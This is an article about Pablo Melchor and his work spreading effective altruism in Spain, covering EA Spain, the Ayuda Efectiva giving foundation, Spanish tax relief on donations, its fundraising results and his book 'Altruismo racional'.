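# Pablo Melchor and effective altruism in the Spanish-speaking world

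## From technology entrepreneur to organiser of effective altruism in Spain

Pablo Melchor is a Spanish entrepreneur who has worked since 2018 to bring effective altruism to Spain and to Spanish-speaking readers elsewhere. He co-founded the group EA Spain that year and then Ayuda Efectiva ("Effective Aid"), a foundation that opened to donors in June 2020 and passes their money to charities abroad. His book *Altruismo racional* came out in 2025. He was still the foundation's president in October 2026, according to *La ayuda humanitaria anti-chiringuitos* (2026), a Libre Mercado article that accompanied an interview with him.

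Melchor is important largely because he started early and works in Spanish. In a short history of the Spanish movement written in 2025, the local group organisers Williams, Brennan and Lara call Ayuda Efectiva the country's first platform for effective donations. They also describe his book as the first original one in Spanish on "classical EA", his shorthand for the part of the movement concerned with poverty, cost-effectiveness and giving away a tenth of one's income. He is prominent in a small Spanish movement that they consider still "fairly underdeveloped".

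### The ideas he took up

Effective altruism (EA) is the attempt to find out, with evidence and reasoning, how to help others most with given resources, and the movement that grew up around that attempt. In an early comment on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Melchor preferred to define EA as the question of how people can do the most good for others with what they have. He therefore did not want to call himself a "near-term EA" or a "far-future EA", because these labels tie a person to one answer.

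Effective altruists use the term "cause areas" for the broad problems that donors or workers may choose to address. Common examples are global health, animal welfare and the safety of artificial intelligence. Melchor said global poverty interested him most, but he leaned towards a "portfolio approach" that spreads effort over several areas.

Effective giving is a narrower idea that means donating to the charities that achieve the most per euro, as judged by evidence. Few donors can assess this themselves, and many rely on GiveWell, a US charity evaluator that spends 70,000 hours a year on research, according to Libre Mercado. The article reports that an insecticide-treated mosquito net costs about six euros. It also reports that vitamin A supplements cost about two euros per child per year and cut child deaths from all causes by around 10 per cent.

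Saving a life with bed nets costs more than the price of one net, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. GiveWell therefore estimates how many deaths a given sum prevents, based on trial results, how common malaria is in the area and whether families use the nets. Melchor (2025), in *New Spanish-language book on "classical EA"*, cites GiveWell's own estimate that the donations it directed to its top charities between 2009 and 2023 will avert over 270,000 deaths. This figure comes from modelling, because averted deaths cannot be counted directly.

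Melchor has signed the 10% Pledge, a public commitment to give at least 10 per cent of one's income to effective charities. The organisation Giving What We Can runs the pledge, which by Melchor's count had nearly 10,000 signatories in 116 countries in August 2025.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many people who hold it work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and they often count advanced AI among them. Spanish newspaper readers may well first encounter effective altruism through its concern with these risks. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Romero Cuesta, 2026), an explainer published by the news agency EFE in September 2026, described a movement that seeks to maximise social good, promotes the safe development of AI and clashes with Donald Trump's political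 agenda. Melchor's own work, by contrast, has been mostly about poverty and health.

### Two companies

By his own account, Melchor had been an entrepreneur for 18 years when he came across effective altruism in early 2018. According to the introduction to *AMA* (2025), a written question-and-answer session with him on the EA Forum, he started two successful companies, which it does not name, and sold one of them.

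The company he sold was almost certainly Crazy Labs, a Madrid agency that designed websites and advised businesses on internet strategy. Nurun (2006), a digital marketing firm owned by the Canadian media group Quebecor, announced the purchase on 11 July 2006. Adweek's *Nurun Buys Spanish Web Shop* put the price at about $2.5 million and the staff at 37, and listed Procter & Gamble, Nintendo and Vodafone among the clients. Melchor's share of the price is unknown. The name survived inside the new owner's group until at least August 2022, when BORME (2022), the official gazette of the Spanish companies register, carried a merger notice from the secretary of "Nurun Crazy Labs, S.L.U."

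However, neither Adweek nor Nurun mentions Melchor. The link to him comes from The Org's staff directory page *Pablo Melchor*, which lists him as the founder of Crazy Labs and later as vice-president of consulting at Nurun. Such directories often repeat what people enter about themselves, but this sequence fits both the 2006 sale and his own summary of his career.

The other company may be Regalador, an online gift shop he co-founded, or Honest&Smart, a digital marketing and innovation consultancy where he was chief executive, but the only source for either is the directory The Org. It also lists marketing jobs at Panda Software and Argentaria before Crazy Labs, and a degree in business administration from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid.

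### EA Spain, 2018 to 2019

In 2018, Melchor discovered that he could help thousands of people, and save lives, at little cost to himself. He has described this as a shock, and seven years later he still called it a "happy turning point". He read about the subject constantly, then looked for a way to contribute. His first idea, in early 2018, was to set up a foundation.

He spent the next year and a half building a community of people in Spain who shared his interest. He co-founded EA Spain and worked there with Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Moreno and Pablo Villalobos, among others. The group was nicknamed "Jaime and the Pablos", as Melchor recalled in *AMA*. Sevilla went on to work in AI research and is executive director of Epoch AI, which studies trends in the technology, according to its staff page, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*.

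Part of the money came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports local groups. Its Community Building Grants were new in 2018, and CEA saw them as a test of whether paying organisers would make groups much more useful. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) reported 22 offers worth $623,000, each between $5,000 and $100,000. Almost all were meant to let organisers work full-time or part-time on their groups. The size of the Spanish grant is not public, and the average of about $28,000 is a poor guide to it because the range is so wide.

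CEA also told its grantees that it would measure their first-year success mainly by the number of group members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and got at least as far as an interview. In later years it would count members who went on to work in those areas. It could also give credit for other results, such as influence on donations, case by case. These measures suited groups of students and people early in their careers, but Melchor had other strengths. He said in *AMA* that he would have been the wrong person to start student groups in Spanish universities.

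According to Williams and colleagues, the Madrid group held weekly activities for 12 months, along with several larger events and a weekend retreat. Melchor also went to the movement's London conference twice and got to know organisers from other countries. The only surviving figure for the group's size is the attendance at the 2019 retreat, which drew around 12 people, mostly from Madrid. Retreats draw the most committed members, so the full group was presumably larger, though nothing suggests a mass following. The next retreat, in 2025, brought together 22 people from across the country. EA Barcelona, by then the busiest group in Spain, grew from about 20 to about 37 active members during 2024, according to *The reality of long-term EA community building* (2026), a review of its first three years with a paid organiser.

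In forum comments from his early years in the movement, Melchor objected to the way members discussed "value drift", the tendency of people to lose their commitment over time. He was 43, old for a movement with many students. The discussion relied on about five years of data, and Melchor argued that over a longer span a typical person's involvement might zigzag, falling sharply in one decade and rising sharply in the next. Anyone who measured only the fall would wrongly conclude that the person had left for good. He wanted groups to focus on what each member contributes over a lifetime. He thought the real danger was that involvement might sink so low for so long that a person never came back, and he suggested that groups find ways to keep busy people just above that point. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal.

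His years in marketing show more clearly in what he wrote about names. Some organisers found the label "effective altruism" clumsy and wanted to call their local groups something else. Melchor replied that consistent use can matter more to a brand than its intrinsic qualities, and that people easily overrate an imaginary new name and underrate the imperfect one they already have. He granted that separate names protect the movement when one group gets into trouble, but said they also keep it from benefiting when a group does well. He added that people often need to hear a name several times before they look into it.

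The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) does not list Spain among the groups whose funding CEA renewed that October. CEA gave no reason, and Melchor may not have applied, since he was already turning to the foundation. Melanie Brennan, who later relaunched the Barcelona group, writes in *EA Barcelona* that neither the Madrid group nor a smaller one in Barcelona continued as an organised local group beyond 2020. She attributes this to the pandemic and changes of direction, among other factors.

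Sevilla (2022), a member of the original group, was blunter about the early efforts in Spain, Argentina and elsewhere. He wrote in *The Spanish-speaking effective altruism community is awesome* that they had attracted some excellent people, including Melchor, but that "without anyone dedicated to nurturing it, the community languished". The Barcelona group revived in 2023 and the Madrid group in 2024, with Villalobos among the new Madrid organisers.

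### Why he left to start a foundation

Melchor explained his change of course in 2020, a few months after Ayuda Efectiva opened. His first reason was comparative advantage, the idea that people should do the work they are best at relative to the others who might do it. After 18 years of starting companies, he had already made many of the mistakes people make when starting an organisation and could avoid repeating them, but in community building he would be making all his mistakes for the first time. His business contacts provided some outside evidence for this view. While still running EA Spain, he had described the project to fellow entrepreneurs and to investors in his earlier companies, and several had promised seed money.

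He also believed that if he did not start such a foundation in Spain, probably nobody would. This mattered because work adds much more when nobody else would have done it. He joked that people might instead take the absence of such foundations as a sign that the idea was terrible.

Others did eventually arrive. *The reality of long-term EA community building* records that EA Barcelona supported the early formation of a new giving platform, Karoteno, in 2024. *Let's make effective giving the default choice in Spain* appeals for collaborators on a pilot project to reach new audiences and thanks Melchor for his advice. But Karoteno appeared about four years after Ayuda Efectiva and had a working Spanish example to learn from. Melchor's guess was too pessimistic if he meant that nobody would ever do it, though it still looks reasonable for 2020.

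Melchor's hope that giving could bring people into the movement is harder to assess. A donation is a small and familiar act, and he thought it might lead some people to the rest of effective altruism. It would also give him a concrete example when people asked what the movement did. He made a similar case in a comment on Probably Good, a careers service for a broader public than the movement's existing advisers reached. He suggested that reaching more people might in the long run bring more of them to the most demanding work, and that the same might be true of giving.

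A count of donors who later joined a group or changed career would test this, but the histories by Williams and colleagues and by Brennan don't include one. Melchor now puts less weight on the idea. By 2025 he was writing that effective giving could be a gateway to more involvement in EA or "a destination in itself".

The last reason was that he wanted to do it, though he added that there were probably other motives he was unaware of. He has since given others similar advice. Asked in *AMA* whether members of the movement should start more companies, he answered that the odds are against founders and that people should try only if they really want to, often for reasons they find hard to explain.

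In 2020 Melchor said he was very glad to have spent a year and a half on community building rather than jumping straight into a new organisation, because it had given him dozens of contacts abroad and a much better understanding of the ideas. The foundation took over EA Spain's newsletter and social media accounts.

### What to found first

In the same 2025 session, someone asked whether a giving organisation is the best first step in a country where the movement has no presence. Melchor replied in *AMA* that giving organisations and community groups can help each other, but that where to start depends heavily on the people involved and their comparative advantages. He added that building Ayuda Efectiva had been hard, though easier for him than for most people, because he had experience as a founder, could raise seed capital locally and had certain communication skills.

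Here Melchor turns his first reason from 2020 into advice for everyone. The advice is open to survivorship bias, since people with similar strengths whose foundations failed are not asked for theirs. The Spanish record does offer some independent support. Sevilla complained that the early groups lacked a dedicated person, and Barcelona took off once Brennan had a grant to work on it professionally. In both cases the organiser seems to have mattered more than the type of organisation. But the advice leaves out that, where only a handful of people are active, a founder who moves to the project that suits him best may leave the other one without a leader. Madrid went several years without an organised group, though the pandemic makes it impossible to say how much of that gap Melchor's departure explains.

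He warned those who do choose to start a giving organisation that registering it and building a website that accepts donations can take a lot of work and is "worth very little" on its own. He said that new donors come from spreading the ideas that lead people to give, and that founders should not expect quick results.

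## How Ayuda Efectiva moves money from Spanish donors to charities abroad

Ayuda Efectiva collects donations in Spain, where donors can claim tax relief, and passes the money on as grants to charities in other countries, a practice fundraisers call regranting. GiveWell (2022) lists similar intermediaries in Germany, Norway, Sweden and more than a dozen other countries.

### The path of a donation

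Donors first choose whether to give to one of GiveWell's four "Top Charities", as listed in May 2026, or to Ayuda Efectiva's Global Health Fund, which splits gifts equally among them. Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and Malaria Consortium pays for preventive malaria medicine. Helen Keller Intl supplies vitamin A, and New Incentives gives families cash when they have their infants vaccinated.

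The foundation started with only global health and planned to add other causes once Spanish donors were familiar with the idea. It reportedly introduced an animal welfare option in 2021, but *Tax deductibility of donations*, Giving What We Can's guide for people who have signed the 10% Pledge, still describes other cause areas as ones Ayuda Efectiva "is planning to offer". The guide also gives tax rates that Spain has since raised, so it is weak evidence of what donors can choose today.

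The money then goes to a Spanish foundation, which must follow fairly strict rules. According to *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (Márquez de la Calleja and Cervera, 2025), founders in practice need at least €30,000 of capital and a board of three. A public supervisor, the Protectorate, checks that the foundation follows its statutes and the law. The foundation must also serve stated purposes of general interest, so it could not be completely neutral between causes. Melchor and his colleagues therefore wrote broad purposes that cover human life and wellbeing, animal welfare and the promotion of effective altruism.

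A foundation must spend at least 70 per cent of its income on its purposes. The tax statute for non-profits, BOE's *Ley 49/2002, de 23 de diciembre, de régimen fiscal de las entidades* (2002), allows it four years after the end of the financial year to do so and accepts spending that serves those purposes "directly or indirectly". A foundation that passes on nearly everything it receives should meet the threshold easily.

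The donor gets a certificate for the gift. *Common requirements for deductions for donations, donations and contributions*, part of the guide to income tax for 2025 from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, requires this certificate for any deduction. The foundation must also report its certificates to the tax authorities. Finally, the foundation grants the money to the chosen charity, which buys the nets or the vitamin capsules.

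### Why the money still goes through Spain

The EU's Court of Justice ruled years ago, in *Persche*, that gifts to comparable charities in other member states should qualify for the same tax relief as gifts at home. A Dutch organiser asked Melchor on the EA Forum whether giving platforms could use the ruling. Melchor checked with the foundation's tax advisers and reported that Spain had not adapted its law, so a donor who wanted the deduction would have to go to court. He concluded that regranting was "the safe way to go for now".

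Spain has since changed the law. *La Ley 49/2002 del mecenazgo se modifica para evitar el trato fiscal* (2021), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the European Commission asked for the change in November 2015 and gave Spain two months to respond. Parliament passed it in October 2021, with effect from 1 January of that year, and the Commission closed its case in April 2022. A Spanish taxpayer can now, in principle, deduct a gift to a charity in another EU country, or in a non-EU country of the European Economic Area that exchanges tax information with Spain. Giving What We Can's guide, which describes the relief as limited to charities registered in Spain, is out of date on this point too.

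A foreign charity still has to be "comparable" to a Spanish one. Philea, a European association of foundations, warned in *A decade after the Stauffer and Persche cases, how has cross-border philanthropy* (2022) that nobody yet knew how the Spanish tax authorities would apply this test. Spanish courts had already taken a generous view in disputes with foreign foundations, holding that comparable does not mean identical. But few people giving €100 will want to dispute comparability with the tax authorities.

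The reform also covers only charities in the European Economic Area. *Taxation of charity donations to EU public benefit organisations in Spain*, a guide from another law firm, CMS, confirms that it excludes American charities. Helen Keller Intl and New Incentives are American, while Against Malaria Foundation and Malaria Consortium have their headquarters in Britain, which has left the EU. GiveWell tells donors in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Portugal that they can give to Against Malaria Foundation directly, but for Spain it names only Ayuda Efectiva. Melchor's legal explanation is therefore partly out of date, but his practical conclusion still holds for the charities his foundation supports.

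### What a gift costs the donor

Melchor says that a gift of €250 costs the donor only €50, which is correct under the tax deduction rates in force since 2024. Taxpayers can subtract from their income tax bill 80 per cent of the first €250 they give in a year and 40 per cent of the rest. The second rate rises to 45 per cent for donors who have supported the same organisation in each of the previous two years without reducing the amount.

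For a gift of €1,000, the relief is €200 on the first €250 and €300 on the remaining €750.

| Gift to Ayuda Efectiva | Tax relief | Cost to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| €250 | €200 | €50 |
| €1,000 | €500 | €500 |
| €1,000, in the third year of steady giving | €537.50 | €462.50 |
| €1,000, after giving €250 to another charity that year | €400 | €600 |

The last row matters for anyone who already supports a Spanish charity, because the 80 per cent rate applies once a year to all of a person's donations together. Melchor's €50 figure holds only for a donor who has not yet used up that rate on other donations. The relief comes off the tax bill, so it is also worth less to someone who owes little income tax. These figures do not apply in the Basque Country and Navarre, which have their own tax systems.

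AEF (2025), the Spanish association of foundations, also explains that relief covers donations only up to 10 per cent of the donor's taxable income after allowances. This can affect people who take the 10% Pledge. If someone earns €40,000, has €34,000 left after allowances and gives €4,000, only €3,400 of the gift counts. The relief is €1,460, and the donor bears the remaining €2,540.

Regranting lets most donors give roughly twice as much at the same net cost, so someone willing to be €500 poorer can give €1,000. GiveWell argues that the differences between charities are often even larger, and that a smaller gift to the best charity without tax relief can do more good than a larger deductible gift to another. Through Ayuda Efectiva, Spanish donors can support the most effective charities and still get tax relief.

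### The dispute between GiveWell and GiveDirectly

Because the foundation regrants donations, it does not have to evaluate charities itself, but its results depend heavily on GiveWell's judgement. Melchor defended that judgement in 2021, when GiveWell announced that it would hold back part of the year's donations until it found better uses for them. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, objected that needs were urgent and that the announcement might discourage giving.

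Melchor first disclosed that his foundation relied on GiveWell's research and was about to offer GiveDirectly to Spanish donors. He then argued that critics had an outdated picture of GiveWell. It had started by recommending charities, but was becoming a grantmaker as more donors let it choose for them through its Maximum Impact Fund. He reasoned that if it is wrong for a grantmaker to keep money for next year, the same objection applies to the Gates Foundation and every other foundation that has not already given everything away in cash.

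Melchor also thought GiveDirectly's argument was inconsistent. GiveDirectly described GiveWell as concerned with only 0.1 per cent of American giving, yet seemed to fear that GiveWell was telling the other 99.9 per cent to wait. GiveWell was still asking for donations and expected to spend most of them within the following year. Melchor conceded that many people still saw GiveWell as a recommender, so its announcements could have unintended effects.

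The comparison with the Gates Foundation is less convincing than the rest, because that foundation saves its founders' fortune, not gifts from the public, some of whom may have expected their money to be used quickly. Donors to the Maximum Impact Fund had at least agreed to let GiveWell decide. This hardly affected Spanish donors, because Ayuda Efectiva's own fund divided their money among a fixed set of charities.

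When asked about GiveWell's figures in another discussion, Melchor wrote that no calculation captures all the effects of a programme. He said the main value of the work is that it separates the top programmes from the rest, "even if the figures are imperfect".

### Who pays for the foundation

Ayuda Efectiva began with seed money from a group of local donors, who covered its running costs. Melchor wanted to keep fixed costs as low as possible so that survival would not be a constant worry. When a forum reader asked whether very low costs might hold back fundraising, Melchor called this a fair concern and said the foundation planned to spend under €10,000 a month in 2021, which it could afford until it had results to show.

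Donors can add a voluntary contribution for the foundation itself. In the first few months after it opened in June 2020, these additions averaged 8 per cent of gifts to the Global Health Fund. At that rate, the fund would have needed about €1.5 million a year in donations for the additions to cover a budget of €120,000, far more than it was then raising.

Grants from within the effective altruism movement helped fill the gap. *Ayuda Efectiva* (2022), an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, reports that by July 2022 the foundation had received $85,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations for projects in the movement. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, records two grants to the foundation in *Ayuda Efectiva* (2023), each over two years, with $225,000 starting in February 2023 and $378,000 starting in 2024.

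The second grant raised Open Philanthropy's support for the foundation from about $112,000 to $189,000 a year. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied with the results of the first grant, but it gave no reasons for the larger one beyond a short description of the foundation's work. The arrangement makes the foundation dependent on a few large supporters, and the second grant was due to run out around 2026.

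### How much it raises for each euro it spends

Melchor wanted people to judge the foundation by the money it moves to charities divided by its operating costs. He called this the leverage ratio, and others call it the giving multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that the foundation moves five euros to charities for each euro it spends on operating costs.

Vasco Grilo, a Portuguese writer on the EA Forum, calculated this figure for four organisations in July 2023. He divided the donations each had received for effective charities up to the end of 2021 by its costs, both in 2021 dollars. He did not count the grants themselves as costs.

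| Organisation | Professional since | Costs to end of 2021 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayuda Efectiva (Spain) | 2020 | $273,000 | 1.34 |
| Doebem (Brazil) | 2023 | $6,320 | 5.53 |
| Effektiv Spenden (Germany) | 2019 | $429,000 | 61.2 |
| Giving What We Can (international) | 2012 | $1.5 million | 135 |

The Spanish result covers 2019 to 2021, and for 2021 alone it was 1.72. These figures are poor and imply that Ayuda Efectiva moved about $366,000 in its first three years while spending three-quarters as much on its own operations. Effektiv Spenden had been professional for only one year longer and had spent about one and a half times as much, but it moved roughly 70 times as much money.

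Grilo's multipliers count donations that passed through an organisation, including those that people would have made anyway. Funders care about how much extra giving one more euro of spending would cause, which is normally lower than the multiplier. Grilo also left out the value of unpaid work and later gifts from donors the organisations had already recruited. For these reasons he declined to say which of the four made the best use of additional money.

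A forum user named Jack replied that Grilo gave too little weight to recent performance. Donations to a new organisation often start low and grow quickly, so an average over its first three years is a poor guide to its later performance. Grilo answered that his method already gave more weight to the years with more money, which is why 1.34 and 1.72 are fairly close. That is true, but it doesn't answer Jack's objection, because all those years were early ones.

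Another user, Jason, argued that a count of money moved undervalues organisations that appeal to ordinary donors, because a small gift may lead to larger commitments later. A 2020 survey of the movement gave him some support, as 21 per cent of respondents said Giving What We Can had been important in getting them involved. Grilo agreed that such effects could matter, but asked why organisations that relied on them did not measure them. He thought a few questions to donors once a year would be enough. He was told that donors' attention is precious and that the results might not change what the organisations do.

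Grilo has the stronger argument in this exchange when it comes to Ayuda Efectiva. Melchor himself had hoped that giving would bring people into the movement, and had noted that most of his donors knew nothing about it beforehand. Such donors are less likely to have found GiveWell's charities without help, which suggests that much of their money would not have reached those charities otherwise. Their lack of previous knowledge also makes a short survey unusually informative, because any later involvement in the movement would be easier to trace to the foundation.

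When Grilo looked again in 2025, he still found no proper cost-effectiveness analysis from Ayuda Efectiva. Calculating a recent multiplier requires the foundation's operating costs, but its later fundraising allows a rough estimate. It had reportedly raised over €4 million by late 2025. Excluding about €0.3 million for the years Grilo covered leaves some €3.7 million for 2022 to 2025, or over €900,000 a year. The multiplier for that period would be nearly 8 if costs had stayed at the €120,000 a year planned for 2021, or about 3 if they were €300,000 a year.

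The multiplier would have stayed at 1.34 only if the foundation had spent around €690,000 a year, nearly four times the annual value of Open Philanthropy's larger grant. So Jack was very probably right that performance would improve, though it would still be well below that of Effektiv Spenden, which reported a multiplier of at least 20 for 2023.

### Over €4 million and 700 lives

According to the same late 2025 claim, the donations had saved over 700 lives. Together, the two figures imply a cost of about €5,700 per life, or between $6,000 and $6,700 at the exchange rates of recent years.

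This is above the $3,000 to $5,000 per life that Melchor had earlier cited as GiveWell's estimate. At those prices €4 million would have saved roughly 900 to 1,500 lives, so the foundation's claim looks conservative. The difference could be partly because GiveWell's range dated from 2020 and may have risen since. Some of the money may also have gone to animal welfare or cash transfers, whose main aim isn't to prevent deaths, and some may not have reached the charities yet. If a fifth of the total had gone to other purposes, the cost per life would fall to about €4,600.

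Like GiveWell's own totals, the 700 is an estimate, calculated by dividing donations by an estimated cost per life saved. Melchor has pointed to some of the less obvious uncertainties. Even an effective treatment does not always work, and its benefit may fade. If another donor would have paid for the same programme, the gift saved fewer lives than it seems.

He also explained what GiveWell's founders meant by "a life saved", quoting a 2007 post by Holden Karnofsky. A child in sub-Saharan Africa who survived to the age of five then had perhaps an even chance of reaching 60, so saving two children would mean one more full life on average. By that estimate, the foundation's total of 700 lives saved would amount to about 350 full lives, although Karnofsky used the death rates of the time.

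The figure of 700 also counts every gift that passed through the foundation, though some donors would have given to the same charities without a deduction, or to other charities that also do good. It leaves out running costs, too. Outside funders could have given that money directly to GiveWell's charities, where Open Philanthropy's $603,000 would have saved about 120 lives at $5,000 each. On these numbers, the foundation has still saved more lives than direct grants would have, provided that a good part of its donations would not have happened without it.

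Melchor's own verdict on the results is "happy but not satisfied".

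## How he presents effective giving to Spanish-speaking audiences

### A "tough market"

Melchor calls Spain a "tough market" for effective giving because people have little habit of giving and little trust in charities. He wrote in *AMA* that the average yearly donation is below €250, the amount on which donors get the most generous tax relief. Guillem Lajara, who is setting up the giving platform Karoteno, writes in *Introducing Karoteno* that Spain ranks 78th for generosity.

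Melchor thinks Spaniards have some good reasons to distrust charities, and that a fundraiser should often begin by admitting this. Others blame politics for the distrust. In *Del telemaratón solidario al odio a las ONG*, a podcast episode from the news site elDiario.es, Sánchez (2026) describes charities as targets of popular anger stirred up with methods from abroad. If that is right, some of the hostility has little to do with how well charities perform, and better evidence about their performance will not remove it.

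Melchor says he is not trying to reach the average Spaniard. Many of his donors used to give little because they were very sceptical of the charities they knew, but they started giving significant amounts once they discovered effective giving.

He also blames what he calls "language friction". Most people who would find effective altruism interesting can read some English, but reading a whole book in it seems like too much effort, so they learn about new ideas from local commentators or translations. Few translations exist. When Melchor announced his own book in August 2025, the Spanish edition of Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, a well-known case for giving to the very poor, had been out of print for years. Publishers had shown little interest in other books from the movement because few English-speaking intellectuals are famous enough in Spain to guarantee sales.

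His evidence is the worldwide number of Amazon reviews for two Spanish translations. *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef's book on clear thinking, had 9, and *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, had 6.

This is a weak measure of readership, because most readers never post a review and many buy their books elsewhere. Melchor also gives no figures for similar Spanish titles. Neither book is about poverty. Both are translations, so a language barrier cannot explain poor sales, if sales were poor. The numbers fit better with his publisher's argument that a Spanish author with a following would sell far more copies than a foreign author few Spaniards have heard of.

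### The wedge

Melchor compares his strategy for this market to a wedge, because it starts with a narrow request and gradually widens. He first asks people to consider whether they should give away part of what they have. Fundraisers can skip this question in countries where giving is already customary, but in Spain, he says, "you have to start at 'why give?'"

He then introduces effectiveness and what he calls spatial impartiality, which means caring as much about people far away as about people nearby. He describes these as two "huge asks". When the foundation opened, he thought that asking donors to care about animals too would be too much.

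Melchor soon added the animal welfare option, in 2021, after another member of the movement encouraged him to. He says it raises little compared with global health but the trend is significant, and that he was always going to add causes at some point.

He also adapts the conversation to the listener. A young, agnostic, politically liberal entrepreneur needs a different conversation than his seventy-year-old father, a conservative Catholic, does.

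Melchor is similarly gentle about careers. Some effective altruists "earn to give", which means choosing a well-paid job mainly to donate much of the salary. Melchor almost never mentions this and prefers to suggest that people "earn and give", because an income serves several purposes and giving can be one of them. He has seen how frustrating it can be to search for the most useful career and fail to find it. People can also do a lot of good by giving, whatever their job.

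His book recommends no Spanish charities, but as a compromise for donors attached to a local charity, it endorses giving a large share to highly effective programmes and smaller shares to local projects or charities with which the donor has a special connection. By the foundation's own standard, the smaller shares probably do less good per euro. The advice makes sense if the donor would otherwise refuse to change anything.

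### The argument of *Altruismo racional*

Arpa, the publisher that approached Melchor, is a general house founded in Barcelona in 2016 whose authors include Richard Dawkins and Vaclav Smil. The book's subtitle, *por qué podemos ayudar más y cómo hacerlo mejor*, means "why we can help more and how to do it better". The title does not use the movement's usual Spanish name, *altruismo eficaz*, although Melchor had once urged local groups to keep using the established name. He gives no reason for the change in his announcement.

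*Altruismo racional* starts from the claim that people in rich countries live in a bubble, with little idea how widespread extreme poverty is or how much suffering and lost potential child deaths cause. The publisher's description calls the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty *los Olvidados*, "the Forgotten", and attributes their neglect to ignorance of how much readers could do, not to malice. A remark by Melchor that a reader posted on Goodreads suggests how this neglect arises. He says people have to notice a problem before they want to act on it, so in practice they let the news and social media determine their moral choices.

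Melchor then argues that readers underestimate their own wealth. He says someone on an ordinary Spanish income can help thousands of people over time and save lives, because the same money does much more for the very poor. In another remark on Goodreads, he addresses the feeling that writing a cheque is not real generosity. He argues that it feels like too little only because the giver has the money and hardly misses it.

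Much of the book is about people's reasons for not giving, which Melchor thinks is the main difference between his book and those in English. He addressed several of these reasons in an October 2026 interview for a radio programme on economics. Libre Mercado's summary of the interview does not always separate his views from the programme's.

One common reason people give for not donating is "I already pay a lot of taxes". Melchor replies in the interview that governments have no incentive to spend efficiently in Niger, because nobody there votes for them. This answers people who assume that the state has already dealt with the problem, but not those who feel that they have done their share by paying taxes. To persuade them, Melchor needs his earlier point that they can still save lives at little cost to themselves.

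According to the summary, he told this free-market audience that official aid includes some extraordinarily useful programmes and some spending that achieves very little, and that cutting it all at once would destroy the useful programmes too.

Another reason is that "NGOs are a business", a complaint Melchor partly accepts. According to the summary, most donated money is spent badly, less because of corruption than because nobody properly measures the results. The summary includes no figure for this, and the claim is too sweeping to accept without one. But Melchor's conclusion does not depend on it. If many charities cannot show what they achieve, a sceptic has good reason to choose carefully and give to those that can.

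The book also challenges supposed cures for poverty such as education, microcredit and impact investing, which seeks a financial return along with a social benefit. The interview gives an example from India, where some teachers drew a public salary and paid someone else half of it to take their place. A programme that counted children in classrooms would have recorded a success even if the children learned nothing. Similarly, the number of wells dug does not show how many people have clean water.

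Small payments can be more effective than they seem to someone in Madrid. Mothers who receive the equivalent of about one euro for having a child vaccinated sometimes walk 13 kilometres to the clinic. The payment can be worth more than the recipient earns in a day. The interview also addresses the fear that poor people would spend cash gifts on alcohol, which studies in several countries have contradicted. It describes this fear as paternalistic because it denies the poor a freedom that donors take for granted.

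The last step is to recommend giving effectively, and the book uses the story of the 10% Pledge to show people who do. The publisher presents this as an invitation to a more meaningful life and says the book does not try to make readers feel guilty.

Melchor kept to a single idea, "You have the power to save lives", and left out careers, animal welfare, longtermism and AI safety. He wrote that many books "gain pages and lose strength". He conceded that leaving these topics out could be a mistake, since an open book may be an author's only chance to tell a reader everything.

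### How the book was received

The praise on the publisher's page comes from endorsements, not independent reviews. Singer called the book one of the best in any language on how to act against global poverty. The other endorsers include the television newsreader Vicente Vallés, the data journalist Kiko Llaneras and François Derbaix, co-founder of the investment firm Indexa Capital. The list shows that Melchor is well connected in Spanish media and business, but it provides little evidence of what ordinary readers thought.

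By January 2026 the book had an average rating of 4.67 out of 5 on Goodreads. That average comes from only 27 ratings, and the first people to rate a book are often those who already like its author. One reader called the book perfect for explaining how much good people born in countries like Spain can do, but added that it did not differ much from others on the subject, which is a minor drawback if most buyers have not read those.

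Melchor described the book's launch as "hits-based outreach", meaning a project that will probably have modest results but has some chance of very large ones. He warned that the average new Spanish non-fiction book sells few copies. In his dream scenario, donations through Ayuda Efectiva and the number of pledges in Spain would multiply, groups across Latin America would use the book, and it would reach wealthy philanthropists. He promised to donate his royalties to or through the foundation.

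The book's sales figures are not public, and neither is any count of the donations or pledges it led to. A jump in donations in late 2025 would be hard to attribute to the book itself, because the launch was the foundation's biggest publicity campaign so far and included podcast interviews that could have brought in donors who had not read it.

### From newspapers to podcasts

Ayuda Efectiva hired a public relations agency when it started in 2020, and well-known Spanish media slowly began to cover it. The foundation also looked for journalists, influencers and a part-time writer who could explain its research to a general audience. Five years later, Melchor described the mainstream media's interest in effective giving as "close to zero", although the book had brought him some good opportunities.

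By then he was relying mainly on long podcast interviews. Minimalism (2022), a clothing company with its own podcast, interviewed him about trust, capitalism and the difference between feeling good about a gift and achieving something with it. More invitations followed, and what he calls his podcast "micro-fame" led to the offer from the publisher. He has joked that millions of people have never heard of him, while a few thousand in a certain bubble have heard him "everywhere".

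From about May to October 2025, promoting the book was his top priority. He held launch events in Madrid, Barcelona and Valencia, but saw them mostly as something nice for "fans", because interviews reach many more people.

The published notes for two long interviews from the following winter list the topics hosts raised but not his answers. The notes for Tengo un Plan's *Experto en Datos Mundiales* (2025), a conversation of almost two hours, begin with whether it is easy to save lives. The host also raised suspicions that the book is meant to answer, asking how Melchor earns his living, whether the fight against poverty is futile and whether anyone benefits from keeping people poor.

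Much of the rest had little to do with choosing a charity, and covered Haiti, immigration, climate change and the charity videos of the YouTuber MrBeast. The two parts about the foundation, on what it is and how to donate, took up 13 of the 112 minutes. Melchor seems to accept this in order to reach a large general audience, and it suits his approach, because listeners come to hear about the state of the world and learn about giving along the way.

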